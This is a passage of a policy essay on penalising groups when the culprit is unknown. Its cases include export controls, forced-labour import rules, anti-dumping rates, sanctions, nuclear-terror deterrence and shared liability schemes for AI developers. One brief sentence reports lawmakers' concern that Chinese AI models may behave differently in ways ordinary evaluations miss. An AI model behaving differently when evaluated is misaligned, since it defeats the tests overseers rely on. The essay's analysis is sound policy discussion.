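A smaller step is to extend sanctions from a firm to the companies it owns. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, extended its restrictions on listed firms to companies at least half owned by those firms. It suspended the rule six weeks later, and the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension by two months, to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates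 Rule* (2026) connects the delay to the trade truce between the US and China. China extended its suspension of penalties on certain American firms for the same two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). Companies on both sides gained this relief because their governments struck a bargain, without having to show that they were innocent.

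### Goods from Xinjiang

The US government accuses China of interning Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang and moving many of them into forced labour. US law already banned imports made with forced labour, but customs officers needed evidence about a producer or product before they could stop a shipment.

The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which took effect in June 2022, reversed the burden of proof. Officers presume that forced labour went into anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by a firm on a special list. Overcoming that presumption requires "clear and convincing evidence", according to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Statistics*.

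An importer has two ways to free a shipment that customs has stopped. He can show that the law does not apply, by tracing every component to places outside Xinjiang and firms not on the list. For a shirt, that may mean records from the cotton farm, the spinning mill, the weaver and the sewing factory. Or he can admit that part of the shirt came from Xinjiang and prove that nobody was forced to make it. If he can do neither, he has to sell the goods in another country or abandon them.

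The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reports that by early 2026 U.S. Customs and Border Protection had reviewed more than 18,000 shipments worth about $3.81 billion. The agency had released 43% of the 6,315 shipments counted in its *Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Enforcement Statistics* (2023), but only about 6.5% of the roughly 7,325 it stopped in the 2025 fiscal year. The shipments it did not release were not necessarily made with forced labour, since importers may decide that tracing a cheap shipment is not worth the cost. The release figures also combine goods that had nothing to do with Xinjiang with goods whose importers overcame the presumption.

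Enforcement has been erratic. Customs stopped only 14 shipments in July 2025, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Impact of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act*. A year later, the government made its largest single addition to the act's list, adding 43 firms for a total of 187, according to *US bars imports from 43 more companies over China's alleged forced labor* (2026).

The law punishes conduct, so it matters whether a factory can escape by behaving well. Let F be what a factory loses if it cannot sell to America, a the chance that an innocent factory can clear itself, and b the chance that a guilty one manages to do so by fraud. The factory's marginal penalty for using forced labour is then

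F × (a − b).

If F is 10, a is 70% and b is 10%, the factory loses 6 more on average by using forced labour than by avoiding it. If a, the chance that an innocent factory clears itself, is only 15%, the difference falls to 0.5.

For a factory inside Xinjiang, *a* is probably close to zero. Several large auditing firms stopped inspecting workplaces there in 2020, because workers could not speak freely and the authorities restricted access. The factory can therefore hardly use its right to clear itself, like the drug companies in California that could do so only with old sales records. As a result, it gains almost nothing in the American market by treating its workers better.

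Importers can escape much more easily, by buying elsewhere. But *Over-Exposed* (Crawford and Murphy, 2023), a study of the solar industry, found that some manufacturers had set up supply chains free of Xinjiang materials for American customers while still using those materials in panels for other markets. The law can keep goods made with forced labour out of American shops without freeing any workers. It would change conditions in Xinjiang only if it cost the region so much that the Chinese government gave way, or if other large buyers adopted the same rule.

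Some of the harm falls on Americans. Solar panels once made up most of the value of the shipments customs stopped, and Reuters reported that companies had furloughed workers and delayed projects. American firms with no part in enforcing the law can also suffer. Lawler (2026) reports in *China responds to expanded UFLPA Entity List* that China blacklisted six US companies after the 2026 additions to the list.

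The US government has since targeted far more than one region. Law360's *Forced Labor Tariff Lacks Justification, Biz Group Tells Court* describes a challenge by small businesses to near-worldwide tariffs that the government justified as a response to forced labour. An exporter that doesn't use forced labour can't avoid a tariff on its whole country unless the government exempts firms that can prove they don't use it.

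### One dumping rate for a whole country

Dumping means selling goods abroad for less than their normal price at home or less than they cost to make. When dumping harms an American industry, the Commerce Department can add a duty equal to the difference. It usually calculates that difference separately for the largest exporters and charges the others an average.

The Department treats China, Vietnam and several other countries as non-market economies, in which it thinks the state distorts prices too much for the usual comparison to work. It therefore uses prices from another country at a similar level of development to estimate what the goods should have cost. It also presumes that the state controls every exporter, so that all of them are one seller and should pay a single country-wide rate.

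An exporter can apply for a separate rate by proving that it is independent of the government in law and in practice. It has to show that no law or licence lets the government direct its exports, and that it sets its own prices, negotiates its own contracts, chooses its own managers and decides what to do with its profits. A successful applicant pays a rate based on its own sales if it is one of the few exporters whose prices the Department examines. Other successful applicants normally pay an average of the examined firms' rates.

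The gap between the two kinds of rate can be very large. In 2012 the Department set final duties on Chinese solar cells of 18.32% for Trina and 31.73% for Suntech, the two exporters it had examined. About 60 others proved their independence and got 25.96%, while all remaining exporters got 249.96%. In November 2024 the preliminary rates for solar cells from Vietnam were 56.51% for JinkoSolar and 271.28% for any exporter that had not earned its own rate.

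The country-wide rate is so high partly because the Department makes harsh assumptions when firms don't answer its questions. If even one member of the supposed state-run group stays silent, all of them may get the higher rate. This gives firms a strong incentive to cooperate. A small exporter that cannot afford American lawyers may face a duty ten times as high as a larger rival's, even if both charged the same prices.

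Starting with a common rate for the whole country is reasonable, because a state that controlled all its exporters could otherwise send everything through the one with the lowest duty. But exporters are asked to show whether the state controls them, which doesn't determine whether they dump their goods or charge a fair price. Some of the 60 or so independent solar companies may have dumped nothing, and they still had to pay an average duty based on the sales of two competitors.

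A panel at the World Trade Organization (WTO), which settles trade disputes between governments, ruled in 2016 that the American presumption broke the rules on anti-dumping duties. Those rules normally require governments to work out a rate for each exporter they know about. The United States did not fully comply with the rulings in that case, and in 2019 a WTO arbitrator allowed China to retaliate against up to about $3.58 billion of American trade a year.

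### Batteries that paid for bananas

WTO retaliation penalizes people who did nothing wrong. If a government loses a dispute and does not change its policy in time, the winning government can ask for permission to raise tariffs on the loser's goods. An arbitrator can settle how much trade the tariffs may affect, and the amount must match the trade the winner is losing. This prevents the winner from imposing too large a penalty, but it does not limit who bears it. The winner should first look for goods in the same broad sector as the breach, and since almost all goods count as one sector, it can usually target any exporter.

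In the 1990s the European Union favoured bananas from former European colonies, which hurt American companies that grew them in Latin America. The United States won a trade dispute over this, and in 1999 it put duties of 100% on European goods worth $191 million a year. The goods included industrial batteries made by FIAMM and spectacle cases made by Fedon, two Italian companies that had nothing to do with bananas. Both companies sued the EU for compensation, and the European Court of Justice rejected their claims in 2008.

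FIAMM could not have avoided the duty by behaving better, because it had not broken any rule, so a and b in the formula are both zero. It could, however, complain to politicians in Rome and Brussels. Retaliation relies on this kind of pressure, which is self-policing by people who have a vote but no direct control over the culprit. The United States also gave governments a reason to resist the banana policy by exempting goods from Denmark and the Netherlands, which had opposed it. It lifted the duties in 2001 after the EU agreed to change its system.

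The threat of sanctions may sometimes be enough. In 2003, after the WTO ruled against American tariffs on steel, the EU prepared duties on $2.2 billion of American goods, picking products from states that mattered in the coming presidential election. President George W. Bush dropped the steel tariffs before the duties began. American companies that bought steel had also been complaining, so the EU's threat was not the only pressure on him. Still, this is close to the best case for punishing a group, because the culprit was known, voters could remove him, and the duties never fell on anyone innocent.

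### Who lost from the sanctions on Russia

Exporters in a dictatorship have less influence over their government. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States and the EU restricted lending to several of the biggest Russian banks, energy companies and arms makers. The US government called its sanctions "sectoral", but most of them applied only to listed firms in each sector and to companies at least half owned by those firms. Researchers can therefore compare sanctioned and unsanctioned firms.

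*Measuring Smartness* (2016), by Ahn and Ludema, two economists at the US State Department, compared sanctioned Russian firms with similar unsanctioned ones. Relative to those firms, the average sanctioned firm lost about a third of its revenue, more than half the value of its assets and about a third of its staff. This suggests the sanctions mostly hit the firms Western governments had targeted. But harming Rosneft, the state oil company, is not the same as harming the people who decided to annex Crimea.

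The Russian government could also protect the firms it cared about. In *The Sword and the Shield* (2020), Ahn and Ludema found that strategically important firms did better than other sanctioned firms, as one would expect if the state was shielding them. In *Sanctions and Misallocation* (2022), Nigmatulina found that state help was so large that sanctioned firms gained capital compared with other Russian firms. This is hard to reconcile with the large losses in the first study, though the two used different data and methods. If Nigmatulina is right, the sanctions hurt unsanctioned firms, because the state moved money and contracts to the companies the West had tried to punish and left less for the rest of the economy.

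Shielding is expensive, so the sanctions still cost the government money, but it can pass that cost on to taxpayers.

The harm also spread beyond Russia. *Friendly Fire* (Crozet and Hinz, 2020) estimated that the sanctions and Russia's response cost the world about $4 billion a month in lost trade up to the end of 2015, and that the countries imposing the sanctions bore nearly half of it. Russia responded by banning many Western foods, which hurt farmers who had no say in the sanctions. Yet most of the West's lost exports were goods that Russia had not banned. French customs records pointed to trouble with trade finance, because banks had become reluctant to handle payments from Russia, even for lawful sales.

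*To Russia with Love?* (Gold, Hinz and Valsecchi, 2023) compared Russian regions by how much trade they lost and found that electoral support for the regime rose where the losses were greater. Russian elections are a poor measure of what people think, but the result does not support the expectation that the public would restrain the Kremlin.

The sanctions of 2014 did not get Crimea back or stop Russia from invading the rest of Ukraine in 2022. They may have discouraged something worse in between, but nobody can show that they did.

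Individual companies have sometimes had sanctions lifted by meeting a clear condition. In April 2018 the United States imposed sanctions on Rusal, one of the world's largest aluminium producers, because the businessman Oleg Deripaska controlled it. Aluminium prices jumped. In January 2019 the United States lifted the sanctions, although Russian policy had not changed, because Deripaska had cut his stake in Rusal's parent company to below half and given up control.

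After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments banned exports to Russia of whole classes of goods, including advanced chips and aircraft parts. They still talked about punishing Russia, but a ban on aircraft parts is useful even if it persuades nobody, because it makes aircraft harder to keep flying.

### Chips for Chinese companies

American controls on AI chips for China mainly limit capability too. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to stop Chinese companies from obtaining enough computing power to build the most advanced AI, for military or civilian use. The controls apply to Chinese companies whether or not they have done anything wrong.

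American controls on chip exports to China loosened slightly at the start of 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licences for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200. The seller must certify that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, and that it will ship no more than half as many of the chips to China as to American users. An independent American laboratory must check the chips' performance, and the buyer must screen its customers to keep out unauthorised users. Six months later, a senior official told Congress that exports of H200s to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

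A Chinese buyer can do something about the screening, but not about American demand for chips or a limit that it shares with every other Chinese buyer. Licence applications for more powerful chips still face a presumption of refusal. Moving abroad does not help either, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that a licence is required for any company with a Chinese headquarters or parent, wherever the company is located.

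Most Chinese companies therefore face almost no additional penalty for offending. That would make the controls senseless as a punishment, but they may make sense as a limit on capability, because the army could end up using a peaceful company's chips, and the company's promise not to share them would be hard to check. An innocent company still loses as much as it would from a punishment, so its loss needs to be justified even if the controls are called preventive.

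A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 comes much closer to punishing a suspect group. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the US government fears that people there will pass them on to China. An honest Malaysian operator has to apply because of what others may have done. Officials would have much less reason to burden him if they could confidently identify the smugglers. He can get the chips if he obtains a licence, but qualifying American-owned companies in the same countries are exempt, subject to reporting, so ownership matters more than an operator's record.

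The same rule covers data centres anywhere in the world that rent Chinese-owned companies computing power above a threshold equivalent to about 760 H200s. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the purpose is to stop companies from getting around the controls by using chips in third countries. An operator can avoid the restriction by turning Chinese customers away or staying below the threshold, so it has a strong reason to find out who its customers really are. But a Chinese customer with an innocent use for the chips has no way to avoid the restriction.

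### Chinese models in federal contracts

Some American politicians want to restrict trade in the other direction. Chinese developers publish many open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and adapt. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees proposed barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Congress has not adopted the proposal.

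The chairmen mainly warn against dependence on the models, which they compare to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later paid billions to remove it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) points out that a model may be harder to remove, since people can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The makers of Cursor, an American coding tool, built its flagship model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the public found out only when an independent developer recognised it. A ban on a few named developers would be easy to evade by using their models without disclosing it.

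US agencies also concluded that six leading Chinese developers had copied the abilities of American models by collecting their outputs on an industrial scale, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). If the bar were meant to punish copying, it would be collective punishment of every other Chinese developer. It would also be unnecessary, because the government believes it knows who the culprits are and could list those six. The concern about dependence fits a country-wide bar better, since a developer that copied nothing would still have to obey the Chinese government.

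Much of the harm from a ban would fall on users. Airbnb and DoorDash, two of the companies the committees studied, had paid nothing to any Chinese developer, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). A ban on free models takes little revenue from their developers, though they could lose future customers and influence. Companies that already rely on the models have to replace them. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, although it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, has asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models because they lower costs across many industries, according to Dille's *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026).

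The proposal includes a narrow waiver process, according to Bot Mutiny. A waiver may help an agency that badly needs a certain model, but it does not necessarily reward a developer for a clean record. A 2025 bill came closer to offering developers a way out. It would have created a public list of AI systems shaped by foreign adversaries and barred federal agencies from adopting them, with a few exceptions such as research. Companies could have left the list by showing that they had removed themselves from an adversary's influence, The Washington Times (2025) reported. A firm might manage that by moving its owners, staff and computers out of China, but if it stayed in Beijing, training its models carefully would probably not be enough.

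The chairmen also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically. If a model that passed could be used in federal work, its developer would have a reason to make it safer, which a blanket bar does not provide. But the chairmen think ordinary evaluations may miss some of the ways these models behave differently. In the formula, b might then be nearly as high as a, so passing would prove very little.

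## Threatening several states when the attacker is unknown

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, some American writers wanted the United States to threaten suspected states with military force. They feared that terrorists would explode a nuclear bomb in an American city. Terrorists cannot easily make the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs, so it would have to come from a state, by gift, sale or theft. In *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism*, Litwak counts 24 countries that had such material at the end of 2015. If investigators could not tell which of them it came from, all 24 would be suspects. A threat to punish them all would deter only if their governments believed that the United States would carry it out.

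### Proposals to threaten the suppliers

Gallucci (2006), in *Averting Nuclear Catastrophe*, proposed "expanded deterrence". He thought that threats would not work on terrorists bent on a nuclear catastrophe, so he wanted to threaten the states that might supply them, including those that might merely let a weapon or nuclear material leak. Corr's *Deterrence of Nuclear Terror* proposed a similar "negligence doctrine", under which the United States would retaliate against a state that had failed to guard the material used in the bomb.

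These proposals threaten every possible supplier but would not punish every suspect. Corr's doctrine applies only if investigators can tell whose material the terrorists used, and Litwak describes expanded deterrence as holding the country of origin responsible. Both are therefore more like holding an employer liable for a careless driver than like punishing both twins for a crime only one committed.

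The columnist Charles Krauthammer came closer to proposing punishment without proof in The Irish Times' *Rethinking deterrence as the grim spectre of nuclear terrorism looms*. Writing in 2006, just after North Korea's first nuclear test, he wanted the United States to treat any nuclear explosion on its soil or its allies' as a North Korean attack. The United States would then punish North Korea even if the bomb was made from stolen Russian uranium. Krauthammer admitted that the policy would fail once there were two rogue nuclear states, because a bomb would no longer have "a single automatic return address", and he did not suggest attacking both.

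Some have suggested threatening a whole group of hostile states with retaliation for nuclear terrorism, whether or not anyone could trace the bomb. Levi (2008), in *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism*, dismissed this as "irresponsible and unethical" because it could start an unnecessary war and kill innocent people, and he thought the threat was not credible for the same reason.

The US government kept its threat vague. In October 2006 President George W. Bush said he would hold North Korea "fully accountable" if it transferred nuclear weapons or material to anyone. His administration later extended the warning to all states, and President Barack Obama's administration repeated it in 2010. *Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror* (2007) recommended this kind of ambiguity, because nobody could be sure how well investigators would do or what the attack would look like. But a vague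 threat is also easy to abandon. When North Korea supplied Syria with a nuclear reactor, the United States had only one supplier to punish, yet the Bush administration cited doubts about its intelligence and took no military action. Israel bombed the reactor instead.

Levi thought even a threat limited to the source of the material would do harm in most cases. Russia and Pakistan already had a stronger reason to guard their stockpiles, because terrorists might use a stolen bomb on Moscow or Islamabad. The threat would make them less willing to let American experts into their nuclear sites or to report a theft.

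An invented example shows why a government might hide a theft. Suppose enough plutonium for a bomb has been stolen from it. If the government keeps quiet, there is a 40% chance of an attack and, if one happens, a 20% chance that investigators will trace the bomb to that government. If it warns other countries, the chance of an attack falls to 10%, but everyone will know whose plutonium it was. If retaliation would do the government 100 units of harm, its expected harm is 8 units if it keeps quiet and 10 if it warns others, so it keeps quiet.

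A believable threat against every suspect would remove this motive to stay silent, because the government would suffer after any attack and so would lose 40 by saying nothing. Levi saw a similar effect with North Korea, which he thought had little to gain from hiding a theft because American investigators could probably recognise its plutonium. For most countries, he recommended a simpler remedy, in which the United States promises not to punish any government that reports a theft. A government then loses nothing by giving a warning, and no innocent country has to be threatened.

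### Whether investigators could trace the bomb

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press think a nuclear terrorist attack would rarely leave several suspects. In the Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013), they report that investigators have traced 73% of high-casualty terrorist attacks to the perpetrators, and 97% of attacks with moderate or high death tolls on the territory of the United States or a major ally. Most terrorist groups have only one or two state sponsors, and of the few states that sponsor terrorism, they counted only Pakistan as having nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. They therefore argue that a government that gave terrorists a bomb would invite retaliation as surely as if it had fired a missile.

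This is a good argument against fearing that a state will deliberately give terrorists a weapon. It is weaker for theft, because a group might steal from a country that has never sponsored it, and a list of the group's sponsors would then omit that country. The percentages also measure how often investigators identified the terrorists, and tracing the weapon to a state takes a further step.

Nuclear forensics, the study of debris or intercepted material for signs of where it was made, may help with that step. According to Litwak, the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge argued that Pakistan would hardly ignore nuclear smuggling if it believed investigators could trace the material back "definitively". *Nuclear Attribution as Deterrence* describes the technology as well developed but not foolproof, and concludes that it provided little deterrence at the time. Lieber and Press reply that most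 attributions come from intercepted calls, informers and allies' tips, and that officials who complain about the limits of forensics encourage enemies to think they could escape.

Forensics works best with samples from many countries, which investigators can compare with the debris. Even if they can't find a match, they may rule out most of the suspects. Levi pointed out that countries are more likely to supply samples if they don't expect anyone to use the samples as grounds for an attack. Threatening all the suspects could therefore discourage them from supplying samples and leave more of them under suspicion. Dunlop and Smith (2006) favoured an international forensics team over a purely American one. Such a team might get samples more easily, and other governments would have more reason to trust its conclusions.

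### When a government would strike

In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) model a defender who sees evidence pointing, with varying strength, to each of several possible attackers, and then decides which of them, if any, to retaliate against. They developed the model with cyberattacks in mind, but much of the reasoning applies to other anonymous attacks.

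The economists set the cost of striking an innocent state by mistake at 1. Let y be the benefit of retaliating, which might include stopping further attacks, gaining a reputation for toughness and satisfying a public that wants revenge. The defender gets y if it strikes the culprit, and y − 1 if it strikes an innocent state. If β (beta) is the probability that a particular suspect did it, striking that suspect is worthwhile only if

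y ≥ 1 − β.

If the evidence makes one state 90% likely to be guilty, a benefit of 0.1 is enough. This supports Levi's advice to retaliate against North Korea on "compelling but imperfect evidence". With n equally likely suspects, however, each is guilty with probability 1/n, so the benefit has to reach 1 − 1/n:

| Equally likely suspects | Chance that each is guilty | Benefit needed | Wrongful strikes that one correct strike must outweigh |
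|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.8 | 4 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.9 | 9 |

The last column follows from the payoffs. When the benefit of a correct strike is 0.8, a mistaken strike loses the defender 0.2, so one correct strike makes up for four mistaken ones. A government willing to attack all ten suspects would have to care almost as little about the innocent as someone who accepted Bismarck's maxim.

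The model treats each strike separately, so a defender willing to strike one of five equally likely suspects would be willing to strike all five. The economists acknowledge that a victim may seem unlikely ever to retaliate against two countries for the same cyberattack. They note that a defender whose benefit from retaliating is always below one half would never do so. It would strike only a suspect more likely guilty than not, and that cannot be true of two states at once.

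An attacker can exploit this threshold by adding suspects. Suppose y is 0.6 and there are two equally likely suspects. The defender would strike both, because 0.6 is above the threshold of 0.5. If the culprit plants clues that make a third state equally suspect, the threshold rises to 0.67 and the defender strikes nobody. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence tried something like this when it hacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses.

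Baliga and colleagues found that suspicion of one state can also encourage others to attack. If North Korea starts attacking more often, the defender will blame it for more of the attacks that are hard to trace, so Russia can attack with less fear of retaliation. This gives the defender a reason to deter every possible attacker, not just the most hostile one, but it does not make a threat to strike them all at once more believable.

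The suspects may not include the culprit. In 1998, as the United States prepared for possible military action against Iraq, somebody broke into American military computers through Abu Dhabi. Investigators at first blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. Retaliation against every hostile government in the region would have left them unpunished.

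A government might make its threat more believable by committing to it beforehand, for example by giving military commanders standing orders to retaliate. In the model, commitment always reduces attacks, but the best policy may involve less retaliation after ambiguous evidence. As Baliga said in Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), "when there's a lot of noise, you might actually want to back off". In one of the economists' examples, a defender without commitment retaliates half the time after either middling or strong evidence. With commitment, it retaliates three-quarters of the time after strong evidence and never after middling evidence.

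This result depends on false alarms. Once a firm policy has deterred most attacks, a strange event on a computer network is more likely to be a fault or a test. Nobody would mistake a nuclear explosion for a false alarm, so the result is weaker evidence for restraint after one. The case against striking every suspect then rests on the first threshold, which depends on doubt about who attacked.

### What international law allows

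A government that wants to punish several states also faces a legal limit. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted articles on state responsibility. They are not a treaty, but courts often treat them as a statement of existing law. Under Article 49, a state may take countermeasures only against the state responsible for the wrong. Countermeasures are acts that would normally be illegal, such as suspending a treaty obligation, taken to make the responsible state stop breaking the law or repair the damage.

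The Commission accepts in its commentary that countermeasures may have side effects on other countries. But a government that aims them at five suspects, knowing that four are innocent, breaks its obligations to those four. A state that misjudges who was responsible may have to answer for the mistake even if it acted in good faith.

Countermeasures may not involve force, so a government that wants to bomb a suspect has to claim self-defence, which also requires evidence. In April 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, a mine damaged an American warship in the Persian Gulf, and the United States attacked Iranian oil platforms in response. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2003 that the evidence against Iran was "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", partly because Iraq had also been laying mines, so Iran's being the likelier suspect was not enough to justify the attack.

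Governments have more freedom to use retorsion, the legal term for acts that hurt another state without breaking any obligation to it, such as ending voluntary aid, refusing to sell weapons or sending diplomats home. A government can do this to every suspect because retorsion requires no proof of wrongdoing. But if the government has promised the aid or sales in a treaty, stopping them breaks the treaty, and Article 49 applies again.

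Levi suggested using such measures before any attack. The United States could require Russia to meet high security standards before selling it sensitive nuclear technology, and make military sales to Pakistan depend on Pakistan's nuclear security. Each country could then avoid the penalty by guarding its own material, whatever the others did.

Governments could also demand the same precautions of every state. MIT Technology Review predicted that an attack with a stolen bomb would bring calls for an immediate worldwide lockdown of all nuclear weapons and materials. It noted that the material might even have come from American stockpiles, so a fair demand would have to cover the United States. Unlike punishing everyone, inspections could show which stockpile was missing material and so clear the other suspects.

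Innocent states may refuse inspections, so a refusal is poor evidence of guilt. Pakistan, for example, has treated foreign access to its nuclear weapons sites as a "red line", partly because it suspects that the United States might try to seize them. Voluntary cooperation has achieved a good deal, however. An American programme helped Russia deactivate more than 7,600 warheads, and summits between 2010 and 2016 led countries to give up enough enriched uranium for about 100 bombs. That uranium was only about 4% of the world's stock, because the summits left out military material.

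Mild responses can also weaken deterrence. Baliga and colleagues show that a defender with a less destructive weapon may use it when the evidence is uncertain, instead of the harsher one that attackers had feared. But this weakens deterrence only if the defender would have used the harsher weapon. If no state believes that the United States would bomb all the suspects, the United States loses little deterrence by demanding inspections instead.

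### How innocent states might respond

A state can fight back against punishment far more effectively than a fined protester can. Levi considered it implausible that the United States would attack Russia over a stolen bomb, and Litwak's explanation is that Russia could respond with a devastating nuclear strike. The countries that could have supplied a bomb are bound to include several with nuclear weapons.

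Innocent states would also have a legal right to respond if they were punished. A state attacked without justification may defend itself and ask its allies to help. A state subjected to milder illegal measures may take countermeasures, and unlike the original victim, it would know who was responsible. The culprit could claim to be innocent too and join in the response.

The model assumes that the loss from hitting one innocent state does not depend on how many others the defender hits. It therefore leaves out the possibility that innocent states might resist together after mistaken strikes that each would have tolerated alone. Suppose that there are five equally likely suspects and the benefit of a strike is 0.85, just above the threshold. Striking all five brings the defender an average gain of 0.25, since it gains 0.85 five times and loses 1 for each of the four mistakes. If an alliance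 among the four innocent states would reduce the defender's gain by more than 0.25, striking all five is no longer worthwhile.

States harmed by a policy aimed at others have united against it before. During the American War of Independence, the British navy stopped neutral merchant ships to search for goods bound for Britain's enemies. In 1780 Russia, Denmark and Sweden formed the League of Armed Neutrality to protect their trade, and several other countries later joined. The case is only a partial parallel, because searching a ship is much milder than bombing a country, and Britain and the neutral states also disagreed about which goods Britain could lawfully seize.

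After a nuclear attack, the United States would need help from many of the countries it had threatened. Terrorists who stole material for one bomb might have enough for a second, and the government that lost it would know best how much was missing. Levi therefore wanted even a strike on North Korea to stop short of overthrowing its government, so that its leaders would still have something to gain by helping to find any other bombs. A government attacked for somebody else's bomb would have much less reason to open its records.

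## Would shared penalties make AI developers police one another?

A government has much more power over companies than over other states. It can fine a company, order it to stop work or tell its suppliers to stop selling to it, and the company cannot retaliate with military force. A threat to punish every suspect is therefore easier to believe when the suspects are AI developers than when they are states.

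Suppose a swarm of AI agents shuts down the computers of several hospitals. Investigators find that five developers had models capable of it, but they can't tell whose model was used. The government could make all five share the cost, order them to pause training for six months, or cut the computing power each may use. If the developers knew this beforehand, they might inspect one another, share safety methods and report anyone who took dangerous risks.

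The closest precedents and proposals involve a known culprit. They are still useful evidence on self-policing, because a company that must pay for a rival's accident has a reason to prevent it whether or not the culprit is identified.

### Reactor operators who insure one another

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes American reactor operators pay for one another's large accidents. The owner of each site buys $500 million of private insurance against harm to the public. If an accident does more damage than that, every operator pays a share of the rest, up to about $158 million for each of its reactors. With 95 reactors in the pool, this second layer comes to about $15 billion, according to the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

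Operators also inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company licensed to run or build a commercial reactor belongs to it. INPO describes its work in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. INPO has a budget of about $110 million, mostly from members' dues, and about 375 staff, including employees on loan from the operators. It expected the industry to lend it another 650 people for short assignments in 2025. Its teams visit each plant about every two years, and their ratings affect what the operator pays for insurance. If an operator won't fix a serious problem, INPO can go to its board of directors and eventually suspend its membership.

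The industry's record has improved greatly since then. In the 1980s a typical reactor produced about 63% of its maximum output and shut down automatically about seven times a year. INPO's head later put those figures at 91% and zero, and said that workers' routine radiation exposure had fallen by a factor of six, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* treats the change as a surprising success for self-regulation. But every American operator joined INPO, so members can't be compared with non-members. The NRC's tighter rules after Three Mile Island and operators' added experience may also explain some of the improvement.

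It is even less clear that shared liability was the reason operators policed one another. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, thinks it was. He writes that after Three Mile Island the operators "belatedly" realised that Price-Anderson had made them one another's insurers. But none of them had to pay for their rival's accident, because claims and legal costs came to about $71 million and private insurers had $140 million available.

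The operators probably feared for the industry's survival more than the bill. The accident had halted nuclear development, and one utility chairman told Claims Journal (2010) that "we sink or swim together". The same report attributes INPO's success to the involvement of chief executives, who must explain poor results to their peers, rather than to costly penalties.

A rough calculation supports this. If INPO costs $110 million a year and the second layer can cost operators at most $15 billion, INPO would have to prevent one accident that costs them the full amount about every 136 years to pay for itself through that layer alone. It may do so, but operators have a more immediate reason to pay their dues, because a reactor that runs 90% of the time earns much more than one that runs 60% of the time.

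### Chemical companies with a shared reputation

American chemical companies also faced a common threat, but they responded less effectively. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. During that decade, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the industry's main trade association started Responsible Care, a programme with more than 100 recommended management practices. Every member had to adopt it, but each company assessed its own progress, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

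King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996. They compared each facility's emissions, weighted by toxicity, with those of facilities of the same size and type. Companies that joined Responsible Care polluted more than similar companies to begin with and improved more slowly than non-members. The slower improvement was no longer statistically significant when they allowed for fixed differences between companies. So the study is weak evidence that the programme did harm, and it gives no sign that it helped. The industry as a whole cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the period.

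King and Lenox suspect that some companies joined to look more responsible than they were. If outsiders cannot tell a clean company from a dirty one, membership makes both look responsible. The members shared an interest in the industry's reputation, which a trade association can improve without improving the factories. AI developers under a shared penalty might likewise spend their money arguing that an incident was not an AI incident.

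Reactor operators had less room for this because the NRC could shut down an individual plant. King and Lenox report that INPO twice showed its own assessments to the NRC, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. So the more successful of the two schemes had a regulator that could punish the company at fault, which a government can't do when it doesn't know the culprit. The operators were also few, and regulation limited competition between them. Frontier AI developers are about as few, but they compete much harder.

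### Proposals for an AI pool

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) contains the AI proposal closest to Price-Anderson. If one developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the others would have to pay the rest, in most cases only after the culprit had exhausted its own money. Friedman expects this to lead developers to monitor one another, share safety tools and perhaps form a mutual insurer, as many of the largest American law firms have done.

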